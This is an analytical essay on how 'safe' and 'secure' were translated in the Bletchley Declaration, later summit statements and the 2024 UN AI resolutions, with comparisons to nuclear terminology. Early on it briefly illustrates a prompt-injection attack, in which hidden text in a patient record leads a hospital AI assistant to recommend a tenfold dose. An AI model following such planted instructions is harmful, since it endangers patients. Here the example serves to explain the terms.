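# How "safe" and "secure" were translated in international AI declarations and UN resolutions

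## Safety, security and the making of multilingual texts

Since late 2023, governments have endorsed a series of international texts on artificial intelligence (AI). Summits at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024) and Paris (February 2025) each ended with at least one statement. The United Nations General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States in March and the other by China in July. These texts set out a shared vocabulary but few detailed rules. The central words are "safe" and "secure", and the UN resolutions call for AI systems that are "safe, secure and trustworthy".

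English has separate words for safety and security, but several other languages ordinarily use one word for both: *anquan* (安全) in Chinese, *bezopasnost* (безопасность) in Russian, and *seguridad* in Spanish. The language versions of these texts therefore do not always match, and some analysts argue that this lets governments accept the same document while interpreting its commitments differently. Before comparing the versions, it helps to know whether these languages could have distinguished the two ideas and who translates the texts.

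### Two kinds of protection

Safety here means protection from harm that a system causes by accident, failure or unintended behaviour. For example, a chatbot might mistakenly tell a patient to combine two medicines that are dangerous together, without anyone having attacked it or meant the patient harm. Security means protection of a system, or of a state, from deliberate attack, theft or misuse. A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it answers) has breached security even if the model never gives bad advice, and can then run it without the developer's safeguards.

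Some cases involve both safety and security. An attacker might hide an instruction in a patient's electronic file, so that a hospital's AI assistant treats it as a command and recommends ten times the correct dose. The attack is deliberate, but it harms the patient by making the assistant behave in a way its developer never intended. Engineers could keep hostile text away from the model, or train the model to refuse to recommend a lethal dose whatever it has read.

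Nuclear regulators have dealt with this overlap for decades. In its glossary for its drafters and translators, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022) defines nuclear safety as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, so that workers, the public and the environment face no undue radiation risk. It defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to crimes and other deliberate unauthorised acts that involve nuclear material or facilities. The agency adds that there is "not an exact distinction" between the general terms, since security deals with intentional acts, while safety deals with harm from radiation "whatever the cause". On that reading, sabotage that releases radiation concerns both, and safety is in this respect the broader idea.

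The difference between safety and security affects how analysts assess risk. The IAEA notes in the Spanish edition that safety analysts usually calculate risk from the frequency of random events, whereas security analysts can almost never give a probability, because the event depends on human decisions. Much the same is true of AI. A tester can put a thousand medical questions to a model and count the errors, but has no comparable sample of thieves from which to estimate the risk of theft.

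"Security" can also mean the protection of a state rather than a machine. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, quotes the principle behind China's 2023 measures on generative AI as "giving equal importance to development and security". "Security" is a fair translation of the Chinese word, *anquan*, because the same measures forbid AI output that incites subversion or endangers national security. "Safety" would not have been wrong, but each English word leaves out part of what *anquan* covers.

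### How the nuclear field separates the words

The IAEA publishes its safety standards and security guidance as separate series and has six official languages, so it could hardly use one word for both ideas. One stated purpose of its glossary is to make translation easier. The table below shows the agency's pairs of terms, and the last column translates the security term literally back into English.

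| Language | Nuclear safety | Nuclear security | Back-translation of the security term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 核安全 (*he anquan*) | 核保安 (*he bao'an*), later 核安保 (*he anbao*) | nuclear guarding |
| French | *sûreté nucléaire* | *sécurité nucléaire* | nuclear security |
| Arabic | الأمان النووي (*al-aman al-nawawi*) | الأمن النووي (*al-amn al-nawawi*) | nuclear security |
| Russian | ядерная безопасность (*yadernaya bezopasnost*) | физическая ядерная безопасность (*fizicheskaya yadernaya bezopasnost*) | physical nuclear safety/security |
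| Spanish | *seguridad (tecnológica) nuclear* | *seguridad física nuclear* | physical nuclear safety/security |

French and Arabic each already had two related words, and the agency assigned one to safety and the other to security by convention. GAENA's *Sûreté et sécurité nucléaire* (2024), a short paper from a French association of nuclear retirees, describes the two French words as identical in etymology and distinguished only by practice, which varies with company culture. Civil aviation reverses them, using *sécurité* for safety and *sûreté* for protection against hijackers and bombs. Even the IAEA has been inconsistent. Footnotes in its *Glossaire de la sûreté et de la sécurité nucléaires de l’AIEA* (2022) list a 1989 code on the *sûreté* of nuclear power plants as a volume in the *collection Sécurité*, the agency's old French name for its "Safety Series", so both words stand for "safety"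 in the same reference.

Chinese kept *anquan* for safety and adopted a second word for security. In the IAEA's *国际原子能机构安全术语* (2007), the Chinese edition of an earlier glossary, that word is *bao'an*, which also means "security guard" in everyday speech. By the 2018 edition, the agency had reversed the two characters to make *anbao*. In the preface, it explained that it had left out nuclear security terms because work to revise and harmonise them was unfinished.

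Russian and Spanish each use one noun for both safety and security, so they needed an adjective to tell the two meanings apart. The IAEA's *Глоссарий МАГАТЭ по вопросам безопасности* (2007) uses "nuclear *bezopasnost*" for safety and adds "physical" for security. Spanish can add *tecnológica* to *seguridad* for safety and *física* for security, but the agency puts *tecnológica* in brackets and often drops it.

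These pairs work only if writers use them consistently. In the introduction to the 2007 glossary, the Chinese translator wrote of acts that breach *bao'an*, which clearly means security. In the same place, the Russian translator wrote of breaches "in the system of *bezopasnost*" without the word "physical", so a Russian reader has to guess whether the agency meant safety or security. The Spanish *seguridad nuclear* is also ambiguous. It means nuclear safety in the title of *Seguridad nuclear y radiológica* (2022), a report by the IAEA's director general, but nuclear security in the title of the agency's *Plan de Seguridad Nuclear*, which the IAEA cites in its Spanish glossary.

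The Arabic words for safety (*aman*) and security (*amn*) differ by a single letter. On its Arabic website, the IAEA uses *aman* for installations and *amn* for nuclear materials. However, *اتفاقية لسنة 2009 بشأن الأمان النووي* (2009), the entry for the Convention on Nuclear Safety in the Libyan legal database security-legislation.ly, uses *aman* in its heading and *amn* for the same treaty in the first sentence below it. The IAEA lists "nuclear safety" and "nuclear security" among phrases open to "misunderstanding, misrepresentation or mistranslation".

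The five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which diplomats call the P5, have negotiated a glossary among themselves. Their experts worked by consensus, with meetings in Beijing and London, and devoted a chapter to "Nuclear Safety and Security" (P5, 2022).

Translators can therefore keep the two ideas apart in all these languages when an institution gives them a reason and a set of terms. A merged rendering, which uses one word where the English has two, is a choice or a habit, not a requirement of grammar. But the nuclear vocabulary was not necessarily right for AI texts. "Physical" suits fences and guards better than protection against theft over a computer network. The IAEA's convention produces *seguridad física de la información*, "physical security of information", as its Spanish term for information security. The nuclear terms also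 rest on decades of standards work, whereas the AI phrase was less than a year old in March 2024.

### How a General Assembly resolution gets six versions

A resolution begins as a draft from one or more member states. Diplomats then negotiate it in informal meetings, nearly always in English, where they do most of their arguing over wording. The United States led these negotiations for the first AI resolution, and the consultations also included companies and civil society, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy*.

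The sponsors then submit the draft to the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, which issues it with an "L" in its number, for limited distribution. The draft that became resolution 78/265 is A/78/L.49. Its library record, the United Nations' *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), gives the date as 11 March 2024, lists 55 initial sponsors, and includes files in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish.

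Documents at this stage normally carry a line naming the language of the copy and the language of the original. The IAEA follows the same practice, marking the Spanish copy of its director general's report "Español, Original: inglés". On a draft resolution, this line helps distinguish the text the sponsors submitted from its translations.

Secretariat translators produce those other versions, working to tight deadlines. If an earlier resolution or the UN's terminology database already has an equivalent for a phrase, they normally reuse it, so an early choice can pass from one resolution to the next without anyone reconsidering it. They have more freedom when a phrase is new. The Chinese version of the March 2024 resolution, for instance, uses *kekao* (可靠), "reliable", where the English has "secure".

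Under the General Assembly's rules of procedure, delegations should generally have a draft by the day before they act on it. Governments can add their names as sponsors in the meantime, and dozens did so here, including China. The Assembly adopted the text on 21 March 2024 without a vote because no member insisted on one, but members may still have read the text differently. A government with doubts can let a resolution pass and still deliver an explanation of position, a statement that records how it understands the text.

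After adoption, Secretariat editors check the six language versions against one another and issue the resolution under its final number. All six are then official UN versions. They normally omit the line naming the original language, so the Chinese text no longer looks like a translation. Delegations that find a mistake can ask for a correction.

A UN staff translator ordinarily chooses the Chinese words first, which matters when someone suggests that a government slipped its own meaning into a UN text. A government could lobby for a particular term, or notice a convenient one and leave it alone, but the wording alone is not proof of either.

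### Summit statements and national translations

An AI summit has no fixed list of official languages and no permanent translation service. The host government circulates drafts, usually in English, records which countries endorse the final text, and posts it on a government website, sometimes with versions in other languages. A participating government that wants a translation for its public makes its own or leaves the work to the press. The other participants do not check these translations, and two ministries in the same government may well translate the text differently.

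If a ministry produced such a translation, it is better evidence of that government's preferred vocabulary than an official UN version, but poor evidence of what the participants agreed on, because no other participant agreed to its wording.

### What the texts bind governments to

Neither kind of text binds governments as a treaty does. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly makes recommendations to member states on matters like AI, and can bind them chiefly on the UN's own budget and organisation. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* notes that Resolution 78/265 sets goals and principles but does "not create rules" or start work on a binding instrument. Still, in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) accepted that General Assembly resolutions can sometimes provide evidence that a customary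 rule exists or is emerging. Negotiators also like to reuse wording that every government has already let through.

The AI summit statements are political commitments, so a government that ignores one may lose some goodwill but breaks no legal obligation. A document's title does not settle its legal status; in 1994 the ICJ treated the signed minutes of a meeting of Gulf foreign ministers as a treaty. But the summit statements have no provision for ratification or entry into force, and their verbs express intention and resolve.

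Article 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties governs conflicts between language versions of a treaty. If the parties have authenticated a treaty in several languages, each version has equal authority unless they have agreed that one prevails. A version in any other language is authentic only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree. Interpreters presume that the terms mean the same in every authentic version. If a comparison shows a difference, they first try to resolve it by the ordinary methods of interpretation, considering the wording, its context, the treaty's purpose and, if necessary, the negotiating history. If the difference remains and no version has priority, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

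The Convention on Nuclear Safety is authentic in all six UN languages. If one article of the Arabic version used *amn* (security) where the other five versions used a word for safety, a lawyer could not dismiss the Arabic as a bad translation, and an Arabic-speaking government could not rely on it alone. The convention's subject and the other five versions would almost certainly lead both to read the word as "safety".

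Article 33 does not directly govern the AI texts, because the Vienna Convention applies to treaties, which it defines as written agreements between states that international law governs. A resolution is an act of a UN body. Lawyers still borrow from the treaty rules when they interpret resolutions. In its 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo, the ICJ found that the convention's general rules of interpretation may offer guidance on Security Council resolutions, although other factors also count. That reasoning could easily be extended to General Assembly resolutions and to Article 33. A summit statement looks more like an agreement between states, but the participants did not intend international law to govern it. Even if applied by analogy, Article 33 would give a national translation little authority, because the other participants never authenticated it.

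The Chinese version of a UN resolution has a fair claim to the same respect as the English, unlike a Chinese ministry's translation of a summit statement. A court is unlikely to rule on either. Governments also argued over language versions in older diplomacy, and political pressure mostly decided those disputes.

### Where "safe, secure and trustworthy" came from

*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* traces the resolution's adjectives "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" to the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, which has all three in its title. The order also directed officials to lead efforts towards an international framework for AI, and the resolution followed from that instruction.

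In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US federal standards agency, published a framework for managing AI risk. It lists "safe", "secure and resilient" and "valid and reliable" among several separate characteristics of a trustworthy system.

In July 2023 seven large American AI companies gave the White House voluntary commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. Under "safety", they promised to test their models before release and share information about risks. Under "security", they promised to protect unreleased model weights from outside hackers and disloyal staff, as in the theft example above. "Trust" included marking AI-generated content and publishing what a model can and cannot do. No later text comes as close to spelling out what each adjective covers. Even so, the categories overlapped, because the testing under "safety" was to look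 for deliberate misuse, including help with biological and cyber attacks, which is a security matter in the sense used here.

The executive order turned part of this into instructions by requiring developers of powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the US government and telling federal agencies to set standards and create tests for safe, secure and trustworthy systems. On the same day, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, welcomed a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Both documents came out of the Hiroshima Process, which Japan had started as that year's chair, and both state the aim of promoting "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI worldwide". The Japanese government usually translates the phrase with *anzen* for "safe" and *anshin*, "peace of mind", for "secure", so translators outside China did not use the obvious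 word for security either.

President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but by then the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" was also in UN resolutions, which no single government could revoke. The phrase was still new in the autumn of 2023. Ministers met at Bletchley Park two days after the order and the G7 documents appeared, at a meeting the British hosts had named the AI Safety Summit, using only the noun "safety" rather than the three adjectives.

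## The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023

The governments at the AI Safety Summit issued the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. It is a little over a thousand words long and deals mainly with "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time. The participants resolved to identify the risks of such models together, build policies to address those risks, and support an international network of safety research.

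The published text, UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has no signatures. It ends with a list of "the countries represented", 28 states and the European Union, and a note that New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. Participants nevertheless spoke of signing it, including Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation in *Ukraine signed international declaration on AI safety* (2023).

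The signatories include the United States, China, India, Japan, France, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not Russia. Russian is therefore the only one of the six UN languages that is not a national official language of any signatory.

### What the English text means by safety

By word count, the declaration is overwhelmingly a safety text. The table excludes the title, which contains one more "Safety".

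| Word | Uses | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 3 | the manner in which people design and use AI; the development of AI; AI itself |
| safety | 12 | safety as a goal or a quality of AI systems (5); safety risks (2); safety testing (2); research on frontier AI safety (2); the name of future summits (1) |
| secure | 0 | – |
| security | 1 | food security |
| cybersecurity | 1 | a field in which frontier AI could do particular damage |

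The declaration barely mentions "security" in the sense of guarding AI systems. It lists cybersecurity, alongside biotechnology, as an area where the participants were especially worried about what frontier models might do. It does not mention protecting model weights, which American companies had included in their "security" commitments in July 2023.

In the Bletchley Declaration, "safety" covers deliberate misuse as well as accidents. Directly after introducing the "particular safety risks" of frontier AI, the declaration names "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as sources of risk. The second phrase roughly means that a system might pursue something its developers did not want and that they might fail to stop it. The declaration also warns of serious harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", and asks developers to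 guard against misuse.

Like the American companies, the English drafters had therefore put part of security under the word "safety". A translation into a language with a single word for both ideas loses less of the distinction than it otherwise would, because the English text already blurs it.

Some signatories also read security into the declaration when no translation was involved. The Canadian government's English press notice, *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023), reported that the declaration emphasised the need to "safety-test" models against "critical national security and societal risks". The words "national security" do not appear in the declaration and probably come from a separate statement on testing that the British chair issued on the summit's second day.

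Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation described the declaration as one on "artificial intelligence safety", but the deputy minister it quoted, Georgiy Dubynskiy, discussed cybersecurity and how AI can help attackers, as might be expected of an official in a country at war.

### The missing official translations

No official translation of the declaration into Chinese, French, Spanish, Arabic, Japanese or Korean has surfaced, although one could still exist on a ministry's website or in a document circulated at the UN. The best evidence that governments did without translations comes from Canada, whose federal institutions must by law serve the public in both English and French. The Government of Canada's French notice, *Le Canada contribue à façonner le dialogue mondial sur l'utilisation sécuritaire* (2023), marks its link to the declaration "(anglais)", so Canada apparently had no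 French text to offer on 3 November 2023.

Most readers of other languages had to rely on the press. The Shanghai news outlet The Paper translated several sentences of the declaration into Chinese for an article, *首个全球性AI声明*, which Huanqiu, the website of the state-run *Global Times*, carried on 2 November. About nine days later, the *Global Times* ran a longer article by two of its own reporters, *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?* (Cui and Chen, 2023). The two articles use different characters for "Bletchley" and different Chinese names for the British technology minister, Michelle Donelan, which suggests that each newsroom made its own translation and neither had a ministry's text to copy from.

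The Spanish wording below comes from a trade news site, esmartcity.es (2023). The Japanese comes from the Japanese foreign ministry's provisional translation of the May 2024 Seoul Declaration, and the Korean from a report by Yoo, Noh and colleagues at South Korea's Software Policy and Research Institute. Both are later documents that refer back to Bletchley. None of the three sources is an official version of the Bletchley text. Where a source has no equivalent of an English phrase, the table gives the nearest wording or a dash.

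| Source and status | Name of the summit | "In a manner that is safe" | "Frontier AI safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huanqiu, Chinese press | 全球人工智能(AI)安全峰会, "global AI *anquan* summit" | 以安全…的方式, "in an *anquan* … manner" | 特殊的安全风险, "special *anquan* risks" at the "frontier" |
| Cui and Chen, Chinese state media | 人工智能安全峰会, "AI *anquan* summit" | – | 人工智能安全风险, "AI *anquan* risks" |
| Government of Canada, French press notice | *Sommet sur la sécurité dans le domaine de l'intelligence artificielle*, "summit on safety/security in the field of AI" | *utilisation sécuritaire*, "safe use" | *risques pour la sécurité*, "risks to safety/security", from misuse of *l'IA de pointe*, "cutting-edge AI" |
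| esmartcity.es, Spanish trade press | *Cumbre sobre Seguridad de la Inteligencia Artificial*, "summit on AI safety/security" | *desarrollo seguro*, "safe/secure development" | *modelos fronterizos de IA*, "frontier AI models", without a word for safety |
| Japan's foreign ministry, provisional translation of a later text | AI安全性サミット, "AI safety summit" | – | 最先端AI安全性, "most-advanced-AI safety" |
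| Yoo and colleagues, Korean policy institute | 인공지능 안전성 정상회의, "AI safety summit" | – | 첨단 AI의 안전성, "the safety of cutting-edge AI" |

Arabic is the largest gap, because neither Saudi Arabia nor the United Arab Emirates seems to have published an Arabic text. Arab News reported Saudi Arabia's participation in English, in *Saudi Arabia is one of 28 countries to sign Bletchley Declaration* (2023). The Union of Arab Chambers, a business federation, headlined its own report *أول إعلان عالمي حول ضوابط "الذكاء الاصطناعي"*, "first global declaration on controls for 'artificial intelligence'". The headline uses *dawabit* ("controls") rather than choosing between *aman* (safety) and *amn* (security).

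The Canadian notice uses the French word *sécurité* for both "safety" and "security" in the same sentence. It translates "safety-test" as *tester la sécurité* and "national security" as *sécurité nationale*. The adjective *nationale* makes it clear that the second *sécurité* means the protection of the state, but nothing marks the first as safety. Separate adjectives for "safe" and "secure" were available, and the same notice uses them further down, where it gives the title of President Biden's executive order as *sûrs, sécurisés et fiables*.

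The word *sécuritaire* in the notice's title can also mislead readers. Canadians commonly use it to mean "safe", whereas in France it usually describes law-and-order policies. France later called Bletchley the summit *sur la sécurité de l'IA*, in the French text of the 2025 Paris statement posted on the Gendarmerie nationale's website.

The Japanese and Korean names are less ambiguous than the French or the Chinese. Both add a suffix meaning "quality" (*-sei* in Japanese, *-seong* in Korean) to the word for safety, which makes it sound like a property of the technology. Both languages also have other terms for national security.

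Chinese can add the same suffix, 性. China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before Bletchley. The text that the Shanghai Development and Reform Commission posted online uses *anquanxing* (安全性) in a list of technical qualities such as reliability and controllability. The Chinese press did not use the suffix in the summit's name.

### What China called the summit

Without the suffix, 人工智能安全峰会 could also mean "AI Security Summit". Chinese officials and state media used the same form of name, 核安全峰会, for the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016, although those meetings were about keeping nuclear material away from terrorists and the IAEA had a separate Chinese word for security. A Chinese reader could not tell from the two names that one summit was about safety and the other about security.

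Chinese state media used the hosts' English name for the event. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), a report by the state news agency Xinhua that a Chinese government portal republished, calls it the "AI Safety Summit" and describes the speech there by Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology.

The Chinese statement at the summit used *anquan* in two phrases, which were translated into English as "safety" in one and "security" in the other. In the Chinese account that Huanqiu took from Xinhua, the delegation offered to discuss 人工智能安全治理, "AI *anquan* governance", and to carry out the 全球安全倡议, "Global *anquan* Initiative", a proposal by President Xi Jinping about relations between states. The English version on Xinhua Silk Road, the agency's Belt and Road news service, has "AI safety governance" and "Global Security Initiative", so English readers can't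 see that the two phrases share a word. Chinese readers are still unlikely to confuse the two, because one is about governing AI and the other is the name of a well-known foreign policy.

Some speakers leave *anquan* ("safety" or "security") out of the summit's name. At a side event in Paris in February 2025, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying called it 布莱切利峰会, "the Bletchley summit", according to Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025). This was probably shorthand, since the panel was about AI *anquan*.

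Chinese has separate terms for safety and security in chemical weapons diplomacy, as it does in the nuclear field. In *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言* (2024), the Chinese delegation to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons used both terms in 化学安全与安保 ("chemical safety and security"), but only *anquan* when describing China's approach to AI.

### One sentence in Chinese

The declaration's central commitment comes in its first paragraph. The Chinese below is the translation from The Paper that Huanqiu carried.

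| English | Chinese | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| we affirm that, for the good of all | 我们申明,为了所有人的利益 | we affirm, for the benefit of all people |
| AI should be | 人工智能应该 | AI should |
| in a manner that is safe | 以安全 | in an *anquan*, |
| human-centric, trustworthy and responsible | 以人为中心、值得信赖和负责任的方式 | people-centred, trustworthy and responsible manner |
| designed, developed, deployed, and used | 设计、开发、部署和使用 | be designed, developed, deployed and used |

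Most readers who know only the Chinese version would probably take *anquan* to mean something close to "safe". The word describes how people build and use AI, so the sentence is not mainly about defending a country. The neighbouring adjectives all concern responsible conduct, and "for the benefit of all people" suggests a concern wider than the interests of any single state.

Readers of the Chinese text could not tell which dangers *anquan* covers. Suppose one company protects its model weights from theft by rivals, and another blocks answers that the authorities consider subversive. Both could fairly say in Chinese that they develop AI in an *anquan* manner. In English, the first company's work would more naturally be called "secure", and the second company would have to explain what its filter had to do with safety. The back-translation still makes sense with "secure" in place of *anquan*,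 which suggests that the context does not settle which meaning is intended.

The Paper's translation also changes the structure slightly by putting all four qualities in one list. In the English, being safe comes first, and the other three qualities follow in a separate phrase, "in such a way as to be". The single list was the translator's choice, since a private translation on a Chinese blog, *布莱切利宣言 The Bletchley Declaration 2023年11月1日 学习ing*, also uses *anquan* but keeps 以安全的方式, "in an *anquan* manner", as a separate phrase.

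Other passages in Huanqiu make the meaning of *anquan* clearer. The "special *anquan* risks" of frontier AI come from models that can cause harm, which suggests safety. The article translates "cybersecurity" as *wangluo anquan* (网络安全), literally "network *anquan*", which is the standard Chinese term and is unambiguous. The Chinese translations of "safe", "safety" and "cybersecurity" therefore all contain *anquan*, but only the last includes a modifier that makes its meaning clear.

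### A larger loss than *anquan*

The most serious distortion in the Chinese coverage was in how it translated the declaration's two sources of risk, rather than in the word *anquan*. Cui and Chen rendered them as 有意识滥用, "conscious misuse", and 无意识控制, "unconscious control", and left out the reference to alignment with human intent. They then quoted Yao Jia, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who explained "unconscious control" as AI hallucination, in which a model trained on flawed data produces falsehoods that people believe. The English is about people losing control of a system whose aims differ from theirs, which is a far graver risk than hallucination.

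The same article also shows how easily a reader can move from the declaration to Chinese domestic policy. Where the signatories undertook to build policies "to ensure safety", Cui and Chen wrote of strengthening *anquan* and promoting development. Yao then turned to China's principle of balancing development and *anquan*. For that principle, the Ministry of Commerce's English text of the Global AI Governance Initiative uses "security". An English translator of the article would have to switch from "safety" to "security" at some point, while a Chinese reader would notice no change of subject. But the wording came from two journalists and an academic, so it is not evidence that the Chinese government endorsed the declaration on that understanding.

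## The March 2024 UN resolution in Chinese and Spanish

Translators of Resolution 78/265, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024, had to find a second adjective to put beside "safe". Translators of the Bletchley Declaration did not, because it does not contain the word "secure". The resolution's English text repeats "safe, secure and trustworthy" 24 times, according to *UN Adopts Resolution for 'Secure, Trustworthy' AI*, a report by the cybersecurity news site Dark Reading. The resolution has official UN versions in Chinese and Spanish, so a comparison no longer depends on press translations.

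Neither the Chinese nor the Spanish version has a separate word for "secure". The Chinese translators used *kekao* ("reliable") for both "secure" and "reliable", and the Spanish version has two adjectives where the English has three.

### How the resolution came about

The March 2024 resolution was the General Assembly's first on AI. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the US ambassador to the UN, told the meeting that her government had engaged with more than 120 countries over several months, according to the official record (UN General Assembly, *63rd plenary meeting*, 2024). US officials said the negotiations took more than 40 hours, the Panamanian newspaper Día a Día reported. When reporters asked whether China and Russia had resisted the text, officials spoke of "heated conversations", according to a Reuters report cited by SC Magazine.

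More than 120 other states had backed the draft by the day of adoption, according to Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, a report for the UN's news service. The backers included China but not Russia.

Most of the resolution is about development. Governments resolved to narrow the gap in access to AI between and within countries, and called for training, funding and technology transfer to help poorer states catch up. They also called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. The resolution covers only AI "in the non-military domain".

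Thomas-Greenfield was the only delegate to speak on the draft before the Assembly adopted it. She said the United States understood technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" to mean transfer on a voluntary basis. Mexico also asked to explain its position, but the Assembly's president refused, ruling that the request had come after the item closed. Mexico's delegate replied that she had asked in time. In the UN General Assembly record, no government explained what it understood by "safe" or "secure".

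### What the English text means by the phrase

The drafters defined "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" in the preamble, the unnumbered opening part in which the Assembly gives its reasons. The definition stands between two dashes in the middle of a long sentence. In the United Nations English draft, which the Assembly adopted without amendment, it does three things:

- It limits the phrase to non-military systems.
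- It lists eleven stages in a system's life, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning".
- It adds that the systems "are such that they are" human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, privacy preserving, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible.

After the second dash, the main sentence resumes with the claim that such systems "have the potential" to speed up progress on the UN's development goals.

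"Are such that they are" has no clear subject, and the sentence reads as if several delegations added to it in turn. But because the list of qualities is inside the dashes, it is most naturally read as part of the definition. On that reading, a system whose decisions nobody can explain is not "safe, secure and trustworthy" under the resolution.

Neither safety nor security is on the definition's list. "Reliable" comes closest to safety and "privacy preserving" comes closest to security, but the definition says very little about what makes a system secure. This matters for the translations because one that blurs "secure" obscures a word that the English text barely defines.

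The numbered paragraphs are somewhat clearer. Paragraph 6 encourages governments to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI through 17 kinds of measure. One of them, 6(f), is investment in safeguards, including "physical security, artificial intelligence systems security, and risk management". In English this looks like a list of three different jobs: protecting the building that houses the computers, protecting the AI system from attackers, and managing other risks. Paragraph 6(f) is the nearest the resolution comes to treating security as a separate task.

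### "Secure" in Chinese

The Chinese version translates "safe, secure and trustworthy" as 安全、可靠和值得信赖 (*anquan, kekao he zhide xinlai*), literally "*anquan*, reliable and worthy of trust". The Spanish version, the UN General Assembly's *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros y fiables de inteligencia artificial* (2024), has *seguros y fiables*, in which *seguros* can mean "safe" or "secure" and *fiables* can mean "reliable" or "trustworthy". The table shows how each version translates these and related words elsewhere in the resolution.

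| English | Where it occurs | Chinese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | the three adjectives | 安全 (*anquan*) | *seguros* |
| secure | the three adjectives | 可靠 (*kekao*), "reliable" | no separate word |
| trustworthy | the three adjectives | 值得信赖, "worthy of trust" | *fiables* |
| reliable | definition | 可靠 (*kekao*) | *fiables* |
| securing data | 6(e) | 确保数据安全, "ensuring data *anquan*" | *protección de los datos*, "protection of data" |
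| physical security | 6(f) | 实体安全, "physical *anquan*" | *seguridad física* |
| artificial intelligence systems security | 6(f) | 人工智能系统安全, "AI system *anquan*" | *seguridad de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* |
| reliability | 6(k) | 可靠性, "the quality of being *kekao*" | *fiabilidad* |
| online safety | 6(p) | 在线安全, "online *anquan*" | *seguridad en línea* |
| trusted (data flows) | 7 | 可以信赖, "can be trusted" | *fiables* |

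The Chinese translators clearly considered *anquan* the right word for security, because they used it for "securing data" and for both kinds of security in 6(f). They chose something else only in the three-adjective phrase, where *anquan* already translated "safe" and repeating it would have produced "*anquan*, *anquan* and worthy of trust".

Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that answers medical questions accurately but keeps the model's weights on a poorly protected server. An English reader would say the system is not secure. A Chinese reader would probably call it *kekao*, because it works dependably. Whether that reader would also call it *anquan* depends on whether they count theft among the dangers the word covers, as many would. The Chinese wording therefore keeps some of the idea of security but doesn't signal that security is a separate condition, which a system can fail while meeting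 the others.

The choice also makes the definition circular, because the Chinese sentence lists *kekao* among the qualities that *kekao* systems should have. The English version uses two different words, so a reader can ask what "secure" adds to "reliable".

In 6(f), by contrast, the Chinese is broader than the English. 人工智能系统安全 is a good translation of "artificial intelligence systems security", but it would translate "AI system safety" equally well. A ministry that paid for tests of whether chatbots recommend lethal doses could therefore say in Chinese that it was investing in this item in 6(f). An English-speaking ministry doing the same work would have to cite the next item, "risk management". The difference has little practical effect, since both ministries can find their work somewhere in 6(f), but a government that invested only in safety testing could claim in Chinese to have covered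 the item on systems security as well.

The phrase just before it, "physical security", suggests that it means "security". But the Chinese word for "physical" here, *shiti* (实体), is also the word the translators used for "entities" in 6(n), so even that phrase is less clear in Chinese than in English.

### A description becomes a requirement

In the Chinese definition, the translators also replaced "are such that they are" with 必须 (*bixu*, "must") and moved the second dash. This change is arguably larger than the one involving "secure".

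| | English | Chinese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the dashes | non-military scope, life cycle, list of qualities | non-military scope, life cycle | non-military scope, life cycle, list of qualities |
| Words that introduce the qualities | "are such that they are" | 必须, "must [be]" | *presentan las siguientes características*, "have the following characteristics" |
| After the dashes | the systems "have the potential" to speed up progress | the systems must have the qualities, and can speed up progress | the systems have the potential to speed up progress |

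The Spanish translation smooths out the awkward English wording and keeps its meaning. The Chinese translation moves the list of qualities from the definition to the main statement, where they become requirements for AI systems.

A bank might use a model to decide who gets a loan when nobody can explain why the model rejected a customer. The English sentence excludes this model from the definition because it lacks one of the listed qualities, but does not require the bank to do anything about it. The Chinese version requires the model to be explainable, so the bank has not met the requirement.

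Because the dash has moved, the text between the dashes in Chinese covers only the scope and the life cycle, so "*anquan*, reliable and trustworthy AI systems" literally means AI systems in the non-military domain. No sensible reader would take this as the whole definition, because it would include every civilian chatbot, even the bad ones, and the Assembly would be promoting AI of any quality. But unlike the English, the Chinese relies on the adjectives alone to indicate which systems it means.

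The "must" has limited force because the sentence is in the preamble and opens with "recognizing", and the resolution only makes recommendations. Still, a Chinese official could quote it to argue that every government had accepted explainability as a requirement, and a colleague reading the English version could fairly answer that they had not.

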